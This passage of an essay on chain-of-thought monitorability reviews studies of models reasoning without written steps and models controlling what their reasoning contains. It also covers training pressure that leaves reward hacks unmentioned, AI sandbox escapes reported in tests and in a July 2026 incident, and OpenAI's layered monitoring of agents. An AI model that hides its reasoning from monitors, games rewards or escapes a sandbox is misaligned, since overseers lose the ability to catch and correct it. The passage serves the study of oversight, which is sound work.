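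Researchers now mostly study this under the name "monitorability". Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define it as how accurately a monitor can predict some property of an agent's actions. The monitor is usually another model but may be a person. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes identifying which steps a model took from identifying why it gave its answer. For instance, a model might need to write out a long calculation to get a result but not reveal that a user's hint made it choose that calculation.

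Models can now solve much harder problems without writing out steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described its tests of recent models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without written steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

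Both figures are estimates of difficulty, and they cover only mathematics. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and estimated that the task length at which the model succeeds half the time is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Astra solved so many of the tasks that the researchers couldn't be more precise. Using data up to April 2026, they had forecast that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

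In Ought's thought experiment, each copy of the person had 15 minutes. A model can now do mathematics that would take a person about that long in one call, without writing out any steps, so a program's tidy trace of questions and answers could leave out nearly all the reasoning. Habryka's forecast that written reasoning would become less faithful looks more plausible on this evidence than it did on R1's record.

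Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes at OpenAI. One of their two measures was how much a model can do without a chain of thought. This improves as pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, gets better. The usual measure of pretraining is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens, its logarithm is

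$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

and lower values mean better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the same relationship. If it holds, developers can't easily avoid the problem, because lower perplexity is also what makes their models more capable.

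Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Astra reportedly runs its layers more than once before producing a token. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* repeats the argument that a 32-layer network run twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer network run once. The relevant measure is how many operations the model can do in sequence before it has to write something.

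### Control over what the reasoning contains

Wang and colleagues' other measure was controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning should and shouldn't contain. Low scores are reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily keep things out of it. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, but scores soon rose. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time on reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability.

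A model that can shape its reasoning on request won't necessarily do so unasked. Инк, a Russian business magazine, reports that in some of OpenAI's tests the more controllable models were no better at evading a monitor. AISI's models had difficulty leaving a topic out when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave topics out in ordinary use. OpenAI based its warnings about Astra largely on tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it saw no sign that the model hid reasoning inside unrelated text.

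The trend is still worrying. AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Agents' records of searches, edits and commands are often easy to follow, but these results suggest that an overseer who reads only those records will miss more than before.

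Monitoring still works better when it covers both a model's reasoning and its actions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review on the blog thezvi, notes that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning. Monitors that also saw its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### Penalties for bad thoughts

Baker and colleagues (2025) found at OpenAI that penalizing a model in training for reasoning that mentions cheating can teach it to keep cheating without writing about it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists such pressure among several ways developers could lose monitorability. They may, for example, accidentally let a grader see the reasoning. Rewarding only the final output can also affect the reasoning, because the same model produces both.

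Google measured the effect of putting pressure on a model's reasoning in a small training run that wasn't part of any product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the Gemini 4 Argon safety card. During training, features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, how often the model mentioned its hacks stayed about the same.

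If written steps don't show how a model reached its answer, that is a problem for Ought, because supervising steps means rewarding those that look right to an overseer. When the model's actual reasoning happens outside the written steps, the reward improves only how those steps look. Splitting the work into separate calls gives some protection, since the next call doesn't receive anything the previous step left out. In a single chain of thought, the model can leave a consideration out of the text and still act on it.

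Training can also make reasoning more revealing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The stage measures this with mutual information, the quantity $I$ in the inequality above, so there is no monitor for the model to learn to fool. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, in one case because of training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three, and the method also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models that had not been degraded. The result shows that developers have some control over the decline, although reasoning can be informative about an answer and still omit part of what led the model to it.

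### Whether readable parts make a readable whole

Even if every step did reveal what its call was doing, a reader might still not understand the program. An engineer can know how transistors work, how they make up a processor, and how to write a neural network that runs on it, yet have no idea why the trained network gives the answers it does. She could confirm that every logic gate did its job and still learn almost nothing about whether the software was malicious.

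Suppose a literature-review program has to judge 100 borderline papers, of which 50 favour a treatment and 50 don't. It keeps 60% of the favourable papers and 40% of the others, which leaves 30 favourable papers and 20 others. Because all the papers are borderline, a reader who opens any single decision will find it defensible. The bias is visible only across many decisions. The reader could find it by comparing all 100 in a table, which trace viewers allow, but she would have to think of looking for it.

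Defenders of factored cognition need only claim that people can combine readable parts into a readable whole, not that every combination of readable parts is readable. Engineers do this in operating systems with millions of lines of code by giving each module a definite job and a narrow interface. On this view, making AI systems legible is mostly a large engineering project, and people already know in general how to do it.

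The reply is right about what is possible, but the comparison is too favorable to factored cognition. Software modules exchange values in exact formats, whereas calls to a language model mostly exchange prose, which leaves out a lot that both sides need, as with Yan's mismatched halves of a game. Large engineered systems also fail in ways that nobody predicted, so people may understand them less well than the reply assumes.

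Who arranged the parts also matters. A developer who writes a recipe knows why each step is there, but may no longer know after the recipe is tuned to improve its final score. When agents split up the proof of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, nobody knew the reason for each step beforehand, and anyone who wanted to know would have had to reconstruct it from the record.

A legible system also has to compete with illegible ones that may be easier to build. OpenAI's earlier research provides a small example. A smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power. A company that answers millions of requests has an obvious reason to choose the larger model.

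### Who reads thousands of calls

People can't read everything that large programs produce, so they might read a random sample. If a share $f$ of the calls is faulty, a reader who checks $n$ of them finds at least one faulty call with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If 1 call in 100 is faulty, checking 300 gives her a 95% chance of finding a faulty one. If only 1 in 5,000 is faulty, checking 100 gives her a 2% chance. Sampling therefore works for common mistakes, such as a badly worded prompt that affects every tenth paper, but is nearly useless against one decisive act of sabotage. Both percentages assume that she recognises every fault she sees.

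OpenAI mostly uses software to read its agents' transcripts. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes simple classifiers that first check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. They pass anything suspicious, along with a random 5% of the rest, to a reviewing model, which reads the agent's reasoning and tool use. If the reviewing model finds a problem, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened from the transcripts. Reinforcement learning runs for frontier models and internal use of OpenAI's coding tool Codex go straight to the reviewing model because of how sensitive the classifiers are. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the investigating agents can decide whether a case needs human attention.

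In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI later replayed a recording of the incident through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. The replay was a fairly easy test because OpenAI had strengthened the system after the incident. A live case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later.

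People in this arrangement read only the few cases that models send them, so they depend on the models to select the cases worth reading. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, one of which is that the monitor catches the harm. A weak monitor can miss a plain statement of intent, and a monitor that colludes with the agent can ignore it.

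The classifiers work on the network's internal activity, so they don't need readable steps. The reviewing models do, and Pachocki expects the main methods of auditing models to get worse as pretraining improves. He proposes that AI companies agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not train past them until they have met a concrete goal in understanding and monitoring their models, such as developing a successor to monitors that read the chain of thought.
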